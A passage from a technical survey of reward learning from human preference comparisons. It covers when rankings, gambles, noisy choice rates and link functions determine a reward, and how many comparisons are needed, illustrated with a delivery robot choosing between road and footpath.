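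*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) turns this into a training method without a reward function or reward model. The method runs a group of trajectories from the same state, compares how each one went from a given moment on, and credits each action with its wins minus its losses. Yu proves that better actions get more credit in a deterministic environment where the agent's later behaviour is also fixed. An optimal policy is stable because a little probability moved to a worse action shrinks back, while a policy that could be improved is unstable because a little probability moved to a better action grows. These results concern small changes and do not guarantee steady progress. When Yu searched 200,000 random combinations of rewards and policies, the probability of choosing the best action was falling in 3.2 per cent of them, typically because a second-best action was gaining faster.

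When outcomes are random, the method can favour the wrong action. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins nine comparisons in ten, but its average reward is −1.1. This method would send the delivery robot down the road, because the road beats the footpath in eight runs out of ten. The road is the right choice for the customer's true rewards, but the robot would also take it if those rewards were (3, 2.7, 0), which would make the footpath better.

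Knowing the actual rewards doesn't help if training discards their scale. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. In Yu's experiments with the same kind of choice, this method picked the action with the lower average reward in all 20 runs.

A ranking may therefore be enough during training but not afterwards. If an engineer trains a delivery robot in a simulator where the road is always clear, any reward function that ranks the outcomes correctly will produce the right behaviour. In real traffic, outcomes are uncertain, so the robot's choices also depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which the ranking doesn't determine.

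### When the person can compare gambles

The most direct remedy is to ask the customer about the gambles. To choose the robot's route, the learner only needs to ask whether the customer prefers a parcel that is certainly late to a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of an on-time parcel and a 20 per cent chance of a broken one. To find p, the learner can vary the odds and halve the range of possible values with each answer. Seven error-free answers narrow p to a range less than 0.01 wide.

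The answers are still ordinal, since the customer only names the better option. The cardinal information comes from the probabilities in the question, which provide a scale for measuring the utility of the late parcel. This assumes that the customer's preferences satisfy the lottery axioms, including independence.

Preferences over all lotteries contain more than enough information to choose a policy, because every policy amounts to a lottery over trajectories. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by at most potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Any change to the reward that leaves preferences over lotteries the same is either made up of these or affects only steps that the agent can never reach. The learned reward therefore ranks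 all policies correctly, which matters when training fails to find the best one.

Researchers have used the same idea to check hand-written rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories. The score doesn't change under potential shaping or positive rescaling, neither of which affects the ranking of policies.

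### When certain outcomes trade off against each other

Cardinal information can also come from comparisons that involve no chance. Suppose the customer receives a delivery every day forever, with a discount of 0.5, and compares two endless sequences. In one, every parcel is late. In the other, parcels alternate between on time and broken, beginning with on time. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the returns are

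always late: 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4

alternating: 3 + 0 + 0.75 + 0 + … = 4.

The customer is indifferent. If a late parcel were worth 2.7, the first sequence would earn 5.4 and the customer would prefer it. One comparison, with no uncertainty about the outcomes, therefore distinguishes two reward functions that rank single deliveries identically.

On-time deliveries carry two thirds of the total discounted weight in the alternating sequence, so the sequence is worth the same as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of endless on-time deliveries and a one-third chance of endless broken ones. If the sequence ties with endless late deliveries, the reward for a late parcel lies two thirds of the way from the reward for a broken one to the reward for an on-time one, just as it would if the tie were between lotteries.

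*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that if the discount is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every conceivable infinite sequence of steps the same way, their returns differ only by a positive affine change. The proof counts how often each kind of step occurs, giving later steps less weight. A sequence's return is the sum of each count times the reward for that kind of step, so it is linear in the counts. With a discount of 0.5 or more, a sequence that mixes two kinds of step can give the first kind any share of the total weight between 0 and 1. Some mix of a better and a worse step therefore ties with any step of intermediate value repeated forever, and these ties fix the relative distances between all the rewards. Since the sequences include each step repeated forever, the rewards of the individual steps are also fixed up to a positive affine change.

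The theorem's proof requires a discount of at least 0.5 because a smaller discount leaves gaps in the possible weighted shares of on-time deliveries. At 0.4, the first delivery carries 60 per cent of the total weight, so the on-time share can be at least 60 per cent or at most 40 per cent, but nothing in between. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* leaves open whether the limit of 0.5 is strictly necessary, but the theorem does need some limit. With a discount of 0.2 and rewards of (3, 2, 0) or (3, 1, 0), two different outcomes of the first delivery change the return by at least 1, while all later deliveries together can change it by at most 0.75. The customer therefore ranks sequences by the first delivery on which they differ. Both reward functions give the same ranking, although a late parcel earns two thirds of the maximum reward under one and one third under the other. Engineers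 usually set the discount at 0.9 or higher, so this exception has little practical importance.

This result partly solves the problem that Skalse and colleagues left open. It applies when a person ranks every sequence, including those that are impossible in the agent's environment, but the conclusion can fail if the person ranks only the possible ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of a tree-shaped environment, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state and earns nothing after reaching the end of a branch. In such an environment, the returns can be changed in any way that preserves their order. The single delivery and the example from Wang and colleagues are both trees of this kind. The exact extent of the ambiguity still appears to be unknown when the person ranks only the trajectories of a given environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability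 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the framework further for learning from a person's behaviour rather than from comparisons.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* argues that rankings of all sequences are the more relevant case, because constructing a reward that exploits the gaps in one environment would require detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward would stop working elsewhere. This argument is good for rewards that people design but weaker for learned rewards, because a learner can arrive at the wrong reward in a group without anyone constructing it. People also usually compare things that happened. Wang and colleagues allow only comparisons of trajectories that the agent has produced, since people may find artificial ones hard to judge.

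Known features can serve the same purpose as time. Suppose the customer's reward falls by a fixed amount for each minute of delay and another for each scratch on the parcel. The customer prefers a 10-minute delay to one scratch, and one scratch to a 15-minute delay, so a scratch is as bad as a delay of between 10 and 15 minutes. This is enough for the robot to choose between a certain 5-minute delay and a 30 per cent chance of a scratch. The risk is equivalent to a delay of between 3 and 4.5 minutes, so the robot should take it. With enough variety in the delays and scratches, further comparisons would determine the exchange rate as precisely as the engineer likes, leaving only the overall scale of the reward undetermined.

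This inference depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the customer barely minds a short delay but would miss a flight if delayed by an hour, an exchange rate learned from short delays would badly understate the harm of a long one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the reward is linear, a learner can in principle generalise from relatively few comparisons to all trajectories, but that in practice people usually don't know whether it is linear.

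Whitfill and Slocum use money as the known feature. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which puts improvements on different prompts on a common scale. If a person gives such an amount for every pair of responses, and each extra dollar is worth the same to them, maximising the fitted reward always selects the feasible model they most prefer. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five people, who reported that each one took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Part of that advantage is to be expected, because only the first model was trained on the kind of answer it was predicting. Nobody paid real money, so the amounts also depend on how well people predict their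 own spending.

Choices between guaranteed outcomes don't show how a person feels about risk. A cautious customer might rank every guaranteed sequence by its return, yet refuse a gamble with a higher expected return than the safe option. That customer would answer every question about guaranteed sequences exactly as a risk-neutral customer would, so the learner has to ask about gambles to tell them apart. The theorem about sequences identifies the reward only because it assumes that the person's values add up from step to step. A learner that then maximises expected return also assumes that the person is risk-neutral about those totals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, with a discount of at least 0.5, no reward for individual steps can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion across all sequences.

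## What the pattern of human errors reveals

If a customer never makes mistakes, their choice between two parcels shows which one is better but not by how much. A customer who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the parcels are close in value, so a learner that knows how the error rate depends on the gap in reward can infer the gap from the error rate.

### From error rates to reward gaps

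Let P be the probability that the person picks trajectory A over trajectory B. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in returns gives

G(A) − G(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

The right-hand side is the log-odds of P. Suppose a person picks outcome s₁ over s₂ 70 per cent of the time, and s₂ over s₃ 80 per cent of the time. The reward gaps are then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The middle outcome lies 62 per cent of the way from the worst to the best, so p = 0.62 in the earlier notation. If the person had ranked the three outcomes without error, p could have been anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot customer's rates of 73 per cent (on time over late) and 88 per cent (late over broken) likewise give gaps of 1 and 2, so the robot should take the road.

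The learner can't get this information from a single answer, because it needs the frequency of each answer. It must either ask the same question many times or pool the answers to similar questions. The errors must also be independent, because if the customer remembers yesterday's answer and repeats it, the learner gets no new information.

More reliable people are harder to learn from in this way. When the rationality parameter β is 1, the customer wrongly picks late over on time in 27 per cent of comparisons. When β is 10, that mistake happens about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the customer picks broken over late about once in 485 million. Unlimited data would determine both reward gaps, but a learner with a realistic number of answers would see no mistakes and so learn only the ranking.

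### What unlimited noisy comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about a person whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β.

- If the person compares all possible fragments of behaviour, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain open.
- If the person compares only full trajectories from the starting states, the choice probabilities determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

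Fragments are so informative because comparisons with the empty fragment now show the size of a reward as well as its sign. If the customer picks an on-time delivery over no delivery 95 per cent of the time, that delivery is worth about 3. There is no empty trajectory to compare full trajectories with, so their comparisons can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, but shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. Either kind of comparison is therefore enough to find the best policy in that environment.

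Both theorems determine the overall scale of the reward, which comparisons of lotteries leave open, because they assume that the learner knows β. Choice probabilities depend only on β times the return, so a customer with rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1 gives each answer with the same probability as one with rewards of 6, 4 and 0 and β = 0.5. A learner that doesn't know β can still find the optimal policy, but it needs the scale when it must weigh the reward against something else, such as the penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

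Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of this kind are less ambiguous than error-free ones. They warn that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. They add that many other kinds of noise would not give the learner cardinal information.

### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

Not every set of choice probabilities fits the formula. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition. Take a finite set of options, and suppose that chains of comparisons connect all of them and that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of choosing A over B. A Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero. For three options this means

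ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

If the log-odds are differences in reward, they sum to zero around every cycle. Conversely, if they sum to zero around every cycle, we can give one option a score of 0 and score each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons from that option. All paths to an option give it the same score. The scores are unique except for a constant added to all of them.

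The robot's customer meets the condition, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The person who picks s₁ over s₂ 70 per cent of the time and s₂ over s₃ 80 per cent of the time meets it only if they pick s₁ over s₃ 90.3 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, the log-odds around the cycle would sum to 0.847 + 1.386 − 1.735, or about 0.5, and no Bradley–Terry reward would fit. That person's majority choices would still be transitive, so the condition is much stricter than requiring a coherent ranking.

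The strictness of the condition depends on which pairs the person compares. If the person compares all 45 pairs of ten options, the probabilities must satisfy 36 independent equations. If the comparisons form a chain with no cycles, there are no equations to satisfy, so any probabilities fit. A data set can therefore satisfy the condition just because it lacks the comparisons that would test it.

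Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive an equivalent condition from the data set itself. For each pair of responses y and y′ to a prompt, they divide how often y beats y′ by how often y′ beats y. A Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when some positive function h makes this ratio equal h(y)/h(y′) for every pair. The reward is then ln h.

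They also show that an engineer can construct data that are guaranteed to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one source supplies every winning response and another independently supplies every losing response. If the source of winners produces response A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the source of losers produces A 20 per cent and B 80 per cent, then A beats B with frequency 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B beats A with frequency 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The log-odds that A beats B are therefore ln 6. With any number of responses, the data fit a Bradley–Terry reward equal to the log of the winning source's probability of producing a response divided by the losing source's probability of producing it. No person has compared the responses, let alone made an error, so the size of a reward gap reflects how the engineer built the data and not how much anyone cares.

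Human answers can also satisfy the cycle condition when they are biased. Xing considers a person whose log-odds are β times the true gap in reward plus a bias. If the bias is itself a difference between scores attached to the options, it cancels around every cycle. Suppose every late parcel comes with a charming apology, which raises its appeal by 1.5 without making it more useful to the customer. The answers then fit rewards of 3, 3.5 and 0 perfectly, and the learner ranks late above on time. Xing's own examples of bias are familiar formats and concise answers. The cycle condition can therefore rule out a Bradley–Terry reward, but meeting it doesn't establish that the reward is what the person wants.

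### The same answers under another link function

The cycle condition uses log-odds because it assumes a logistic link function. Wang and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption, using a person who, as before, chooses s₁ over s₂ at a rate of 0.7, s₂ over s₃ at 0.8 and s₁ over s₃ at 0.903.

These rates also fit a link function made of straight line segments. It starts at 0.5 for a gap of zero, rises with slope 1 until the gap is 0.3, and then continues with slope 0.516. For a negative gap, the probability is one minus the probability for the positive gap of the same size. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903, so even unlimited comparisons of these outcomes cannot show which link is right.

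The choice of link can change which action is best. Suppose one action leads to s₂ for certain, and the other leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and s₃ with probability 0.39.

| | Logistic link | Two-line link |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of s₁, s₂, s₃ | 0.847, 0, −1.386 | 0.2, 0, −0.3 |
| p, the position of s₂ between s₃ and s₁ | 0.621 | 0.600 |
| Expected reward of the gamble | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Best action | The certain s₂ | The gamble |

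Wang and colleagues print these odds the other way round, with a 39 per cent chance of s₁. This appears to be a mistake, because with those odds the gamble is worth −0.515 under one reward and −0.105 under the other, so the certain outcome is better under both. Their conclusion holds if the odds are swapped, although each reward then favours the opposite action from the one they name.

The damage in this example is small, because the two rewards disagree only about gambles whose chance of s₁ lies between 0.600 and 0.621, and a wrong choice loses at most about 2 per cent of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. But these are only two of the possible curves. If the learner knows only that the probability rises with the gap, it can infer that s₂ is further from s₃ than from s₁, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. Any two gaps in that order fit some rising curve, so p could be anywhere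 between 0.5 and 1. Even when the link is unknown, noisy answers therefore contain more information than error-free ones, since they rank the gaps as well as the outcomes. But they don't determine which route is better for the robot, because the road is better if p is 0.67 and worse if p is 0.9.

More varied outcomes would narrow the range. Suppose the customer picks an on-time parcel over one that is 40 minutes late exactly as often as they pick the 40-minute-late parcel over a broken one. The two gaps in reward are then equal under any increasing link function, so the late parcel's reward is halfway between the other two. By repeatedly finding the midpoint of each interval, the learner can build a fine scale of reward without knowing the link function. The impossibility result applies to problems with too few outcomes for this. The method also needs the same link function to hold for every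 pair. If breakage is easier to notice than lateness, equal choice rates no longer imply equal gaps.

### Learning a policy without knowing the link

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, prove that an algorithm can improve a policy without being given the link function or estimating any rewards.

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new policies to produce N pairs of batches, each batch containing D trajectories.
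3. Ask the person which batch in each pair is better.
4. If the new policy wins most of the votes, move the parameters in the random direction. Otherwise move them in the opposite direction.

The majority vote estimates only the sign of the difference in value, meaning whether the new policy is better. This is enough to make progress because a small random change that improves the policy points at least partly along the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, and so does the reverse of a change that makes the policy worse. The steps therefore follow the gradient on average.

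The proof assumes that the link function is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero, and that the policy's value varies smoothly with its parameters. If the algorithm takes well-chosen step sizes and stops at a suitably random update, the expected size of the gradient is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ].

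Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of updates and σ′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε_D, is the difference in value below which comparisons of D-run batches may favour the worse policy. It is roughly proportional to H/√D. As T, N and D grow, the gradient approaches zero and the policy becomes stationary, meaning that no small change would improve it to first order, though it may not be the best policy overall.

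This result is consistent with the example from Wang and colleagues, in which no algorithm could find the better action without knowing the link, because Wang and colleagues allow only comparisons between single trajectories, while Zhang and Ying assume that the person compares batches by their average return. A large batch from the gamble is about 61 per cent s₁ and 39 per cent s₃, with an average close to −0.024 under the logistic reward and +0.005 under the other. When the person compares enough such batches with batches of s₂, the majority favours s₂ under the logistic reward and the gamble under the other, which distinguishes two cases that comparisons of single trajectories could not. Comparing large batches is nearly the same as comparing gambles directly, so the cardinal information comes from the mixture of outcomes in the batch.

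With one trajectory per batch, the majority vote can favour the worse policy. In Zhang and Ying's example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. Its average return is 1 + ε, so it is better for any ε above 0. But an error-free judge comparing single runs prefers it only when it earns 2 or 5, which has probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, so the majority favours the worse policy until ε exceeds 0.375. If the judge makes logistic errors instead, the threshold falls to 0.277. If the link is a straight line over the whole range of returns, the problem disappears, because the average probability of preferring the second policy then depends only on the average difference in return.

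People would probably find the required judgement hard. The customer would have to look at a hundred deliveries by road and a hundred by footpath and respond to the average, without giving extra weight to a vivid breakage or setting a fixed limit on acceptable breakages. Zhang and Ying's guarantee improves as batches grow, but they recommend small batches because people may not aggregate a large one accurately.

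Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated walking robots, with computer-generated judges comparing single runs. When the judges switched from a logistic link to a linear one, the method's average return fell from 1,589 to 1,542 on one robot and from 3,055 to 3,006 on the other. A closely related method that assumed a logistic link fell from 1,734 to 1,346 and from 3,079 to 2,831. It did slightly better than Sign-SZPO with the logistic judges but clearly worse with the linear ones. Both robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so single runs are a good guide to a policy's value. In the version published in 2026, Zhang and Ying call the experiments a proof of concept, not definitive validation with people.

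Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, places no restriction on the link. He studies policies that maximise reward while staying close to a reference policy, and assumes that the optimal one belongs to a known class. The person's choice probabilities then depend on the responses only through a single number, which the policy determines. His methods fit the policy directly, and he bounds its error relative to the optimal policy even when the data do not identify that number. The assumption about the class limits which rewards are possible, so it partly substitutes for knowing the link.

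### Reasons to expect a logistic curve

Most reward learning still uses the logistic curve, and there are two older arguments for it. One comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice axiom implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If the customer is 2.7 times as likely to pick an on-time delivery as a late one when those are the only options, the same ratio must hold when a broken parcel is added as a third. Each option then has a fixed positive weight, and the person chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. Taking the logarithm of the weight as the reward gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

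The axiom is plausible for distinct options but not for near copies. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose coffee or tea, and we add a second, identical cup of coffee. The axiom keeps the odds between any two cups even, so the probability of choosing tea falls from a half to a third, although the person's taste hasn't changed. This problem doesn't directly undermine comparisons between two options. For pairs, the axiom requires only that odds multiply along a chain, which is the cycle condition in another form.

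The other argument starts from random disturbances in perception, an approach known as random utility. L. L. Thurstone, who developed it in 1927, used normally distributed disturbances. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) recounts that a model with independent disturbances agrees with Luce's axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two disturbances follows the logistic curve. The Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential, has this property. He proves that other distributions also agree with the axiom on pairs, but that only the Gumbel does once people also choose among three options.

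Yellott then derives the Gumbel distribution from a weaker principle. If someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical copies of each, the chance of ending up with coffee should be the same both times. Among random-utility models with independent disturbances, only the Gumbel model guarantees this for every k. The independence assumption is the weak point, because if identical cups look equally good to the person at any given moment, they share one disturbance, and adding copies doesn't change the chance of coffee under any distribution. The argument therefore supports the logistic curve only for people whose perception varies separately from one identical cup to the next.

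Thurstone regarded his choice of the normal distribution as provisional. He suggested trying others and wrote that an experiment identifying the right one might be "the most fundamental discovery that has yet been made" in psychological measurement. Comparisons of pairs are poorly suited to identifying it, because the logistic and normal models predict almost the same choices between pairs, as a table published by Luce shows. For example, if someone chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the logistic model predicts that they will choose A over C 90.3 per cent of the time, and the normal model predicts 91.4 per cent. Even a learner that knew the first two rates exactly would need about 3,000 repetitions of the third comparison to tell the models apart with reasonable confidence.

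Data can refute the logistic form but can't confirm it, because a finite set of rates that passes the cycle test will also fit other curves. Xing found that human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, fail the test, with cycles larger than sampling noise. This doesn't show that any one voter departs from the formula, because the votes come from many people, and votes pooled from people with different rewards can fail the test even if each person passes it.

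When options are similar in value, the difficulty of verification matters little. In the example with rates of 0.7 and 0.8, the normal model puts p at 0.616 and the logistic model at 0.621, a difference too small to affect most decisions. The curves diverge when one option is much worse than the other. If a person picks the better option 90 per cent of the time in one comparison and 99.9 per cent of the time in another, the second gap in value is 3.1 times the first under the logistic model and 2.4 times under the normal model. To learn how bad a disaster is compared with a minor fault, the learner must rely on errors that people almost never make, and its answer depends heavily on the curve it assumed.

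## How many comparisons are needed

So far, we have assumed that the learner can ask unlimited questions. The number of comparisons it needs depends on what it is trying to learn, who chooses the questions and what kind of mistakes the person makes. In one problem with ten features, that number ranges from about 65 to more than two billion, depending on these factors.

Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each option has m features, scaled from 0 to 1, such as a parcel's punctuality and its condition. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, and the learner must infer them from comparisons. Its error is the share of new pairs it gets wrong if the goal is only to predict answers, but depends on how far its estimated weights are from the true ones if the goal is to learn the weights themselves.

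### Predicting answers

Let Δ be the second option's features minus the first's. An error-free person prefers the second option exactly when the weighted sum w·Δ is positive. If we plot each pair of options as a point with coordinates Δ, a flat boundary through the origin separates the pairs where the person prefers the second option from those where they prefer the first. Predicting the person's answers therefore means locating this boundary, a standard problem in computer science called learning a halfspace.

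In the passive setting, pairs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner must predict answers to further pairs from the same source. It can pick any weights that reproduce all the answers so far. Weights that mispredict more than a share ε of pairs would survive n random questions with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so bad candidates soon fail. There are infinitely many candidates, but they can label n pairs in only a limited number of different ways. Ge and colleagues use a classical theorem to conclude that about

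(m + log(1/δ)) / ε

comparisons are enough, up to a constant, for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Ten features, a 1 per cent error and a 5 per cent chance of failure give 1,300. This holds for every distribution of pairs.

That guarantee fails when the customer makes Bradley–Terry errors. Suppose every question concerns the same two parcels. One scores 0.01 higher on punctuality and the other 0.01 higher on condition, and the customer's weights are either 0.6 for punctuality and 0.4 for condition or the reverse. The rewards differ by 0.002, so the customer picks the better parcel 50.05 per cent of the time. Identifying the better parcel takes roughly 1/0.0005², or 4 million, answers. If the differences in punctuality and condition were a tenth as large, it would take 400 million.

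Ge and colleagues state this negative result for every link function that is continuous at zero, including the logistic and Gaussian curves. Their printed proof needs some repair, which makes the result stronger. They set the person's bias towards the better option at exp(−1/ε) and conclude that the learner needs at least 1/bias answers, which is exponential in 1/ε. But detecting a bias takes about 1/bias² answers, and the bias can be made as small as we like without changing ε. So no finite number of comparisons works for every distribution, because for any number we choose, some pair is too close to a tie for the learner to identify the better option. The result also requires each option to be better on some feature, as with the two parcels. If one parcel were slightly better on every feature, the learner would know the right answer without asking.

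This failure is less serious than it may seem, because the measure of error counts every wrong prediction equally, even though a wrong choice between these parcels lowers the customer's reward by only 0.002. Near-ties also do little harm when they are rare. For example, if the gaps in reward are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the Bradley–Terry error rate exceeds 49 per cent on only about 4 per cent of pairs. Ge and colleagues recover a polynomial bound by assuming that the pairs are spread out enough for the share of near-ties to shrink quickly as the definition of a near-tie gets stricter.

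Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of a data set that govern how fast a learner can fit Bradley–Terry scores. One is the margin, the gap between two options' scores. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that an estimation error reverses a predicted ranking only if it is larger than the pair's margin. The other is connectivity, or whether the comparisons link all the options. If people compare road deliveries only with each other and footpath deliveries only with each other, the learner cannot tell how the two groups compare, however much data it has. A single chain of comparisons connects the groups, but the errors along the chain add up. Inattention can make a large gap look like a near-tie, and Xing proves that without a minimum level of attention no fixed number of answers guarantees the right ranking.

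### Recovering the weights

A learner can predict every answer and still know nothing about the weights. Suppose that in every pair one parcel is both more punctual and in better condition. The customer always picks that parcel, whatever the weights are, so the learner gains nothing by asking. Ge and colleagues use such pairs to prove that, for some distributions, no finite number of error-free answers is enough to recover the weights. A customer who cares only about punctuality and one who cares only about condition give the same answers, but their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any single estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them.

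If these customers answered noisily, the learner could tell them apart. If one parcel is 0.5 more punctual and in 0.1 better condition than the other, a Bradley–Terry customer who cares only about punctuality picks it 62 per cent of the time, and one who cares only about condition picks it 52 per cent of the time, so a few hundred answers would be enough to distinguish them. As before, the learner must know the link function to turn these rates into weights.

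### Choosing the questions

An active learner, which chooses its own questions, can avoid uninformative pairs by asking questions whose answers each halve the range of possible weights. Suppose the customer's weights are 0.3 for punctuality and 0.7 for condition. The learner first asks them to choose between equal amounts of the two. They choose condition, so the weight on punctuality is below 0.5. The learner then offers three units of punctuality against one of condition, which would be a tie at a weight of 0.25. They choose punctuality, so the weight is between 0.25 and 0.5. Five units against three would be a tie at 0.375, and they choose condition, so the weight is between 0.25 and 0.375.

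Ge and colleagues extend this binary search to m features. The weights add up to 1, so only m − 1 of them can vary freely. The algorithm keeps the set of weights that fit every answer so far. It takes one dimension at a time and asks about a pair whose feature difference is perpendicular to a plane through the middle of that set. The answer shows on which side of the plane the true weights lie, so the algorithm discards the other side. It moves to the next dimension when the range is at most 2ε/√(m − 1) wide. The weights are then inside a box whose corners are at most ε from its centre, and the algorithm returns the centre. The number of questions is about

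(m − 1) × log₂[√(m − 1) / (2ε)].

For m = 10 and ε = 0.01, each range must shrink by a factor of 150. That takes 7.2 halvings per dimension, or 65 questions across nine dimensions. In the worst case the proof allows, imperfectly built questions remove only 40 per cent of the range each time, and the total rises to about 88. Making the estimate ten times more accurate adds only about 30 questions to the original 65.

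However, the learner must be able to produce two options with any feature difference it wants. This may be feasible for parcels but is hard for essays or robot movements. People may also struggle to judge artificial options, which is why Wang and colleagues allow only trajectories that the agent has produced. Ge and colleagues reply that developers already select and construct the pairs they show to people, and point to evidence that informative artificial examples are feasible for text classification.

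### When the chosen questions get noisy answers

Binary search relies on questions that are close to ties, which a Bradley–Terry person answers least reliably. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take a majority vote. If the vote is nearly even, the algorithm stops searching in that dimension, because a near-tie shows that the true weights are close to the plane it is testing.

The number of times each question must be repeated is proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)) is the probability of a correct answer when the gap in reward is as small as the required precision. Their theorem as printed includes only this factor and a term for the failure probability. It omits the number of different questions, which the proof includes. In the example with ten features, p₀ is 0.5008. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof's formula gives about 41 million repetitions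 of each question, or 2.7 billion answers in total.

This customer is unusually erratic. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with β = 1 the customer picks the best possible option over the worst only 73 per cent of the time. With β = 10 the total falls a hundredfold, to 27 million answers, still far more than anyone could collect from one person. The total stays this high because errors become more common near a tie. A customer who had a 10 per cent chance of error on every question, however close the options, would need to answer each question only 11 times, for a total of about 700 answers. Both calculations assume that repeated answers are independent.

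A similar difference appears when an engineer tunes a system's parameters by comparing nearby settings. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, ask how many comparisons it takes to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the fastest change in performance. The table gives the counts for d parameters and an error of ε, omitting constants.

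| Type of answer | What the learner can estimate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free, or with an error rate that stays below a fixed level under one half | The direction of the gradient | d log(d/ε) |
| Errors that approach a coin toss near a tie | The gradient times an unknown positive constant | d²/ε⁴, or d²/ε³ if the function is smoother |

The polynomial growth in the second row comes from a tradeoff in choosing the distance h between the two settings. If h is small, each answer is nearly a coin toss, and the number of answers needed grows like 1/(h²ε²). If h is large, the function's curvature distorts the estimate by an amount proportional to h. The learner must therefore make h about as small as ε, which gives 1/ε⁴. On smoother functions most of the distortion cancels, so h can be about √ε, which gives 1/ε³. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these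 rates, even if it knows the link function. The rows are not exactly comparable, because only the second estimate includes steepness.

Error-free answers lose their advantage when each comparison uses a randomly drawn prompt, because they show which response is better but not by how much. Raising a parameter might improve the response to one prompt by 3 and worsen the response to another by 1, or it might improve the first by 1 and worsen the second by 3. The human gives the same answers in both cases, but the engineer should raise the parameter in the first case and lower it in the second. If the error rate falls smoothly as the difference in quality grows, the frequency of mistakes distinguishes the two cases.

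### Maximum likelihood and the pairs nobody compared

A majority vote uses only the winner and discards the size of the majority. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, uses both. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound its error for Bradley–Terry answers and a reward that is linear in m features, whose weights may now be negative. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

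root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs ≤ C × √[(m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)].

Here C is a constant and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap in reward. If the compared pairs differ enough in every direction, accurate estimates of the reward gaps give accurate estimates of the weights. Ignoring constants, the ten-feature problem then needs (10 + 3)/0.01², or 130,000, comparisons, far fewer than the majority vote needed. The learner doesn't have to choose the pairs. It can use pairs that are far from ties, because it learns from how often the customer picks each option. Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other link functions with suitable curvature.

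The bound covers only the pairs that people compared, or pairs that differ in similar ways. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four actions in which this limit ruins the policy. In a delivery version of the example, a customer dislikes road deliveries (a reward of −1) and slightly likes padding (a reward of 0.1). The customer compares padded and unpadded road deliveries thousands of times, but compares an unpadded road delivery with an unpadded footpath delivery only once.

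| Delivery | True reward | Learned reward if the customer picks the road in the single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Road, padded | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Road, unpadded | −1 | 1.36 |
| Footpath, unpadded | 0 | 0 |
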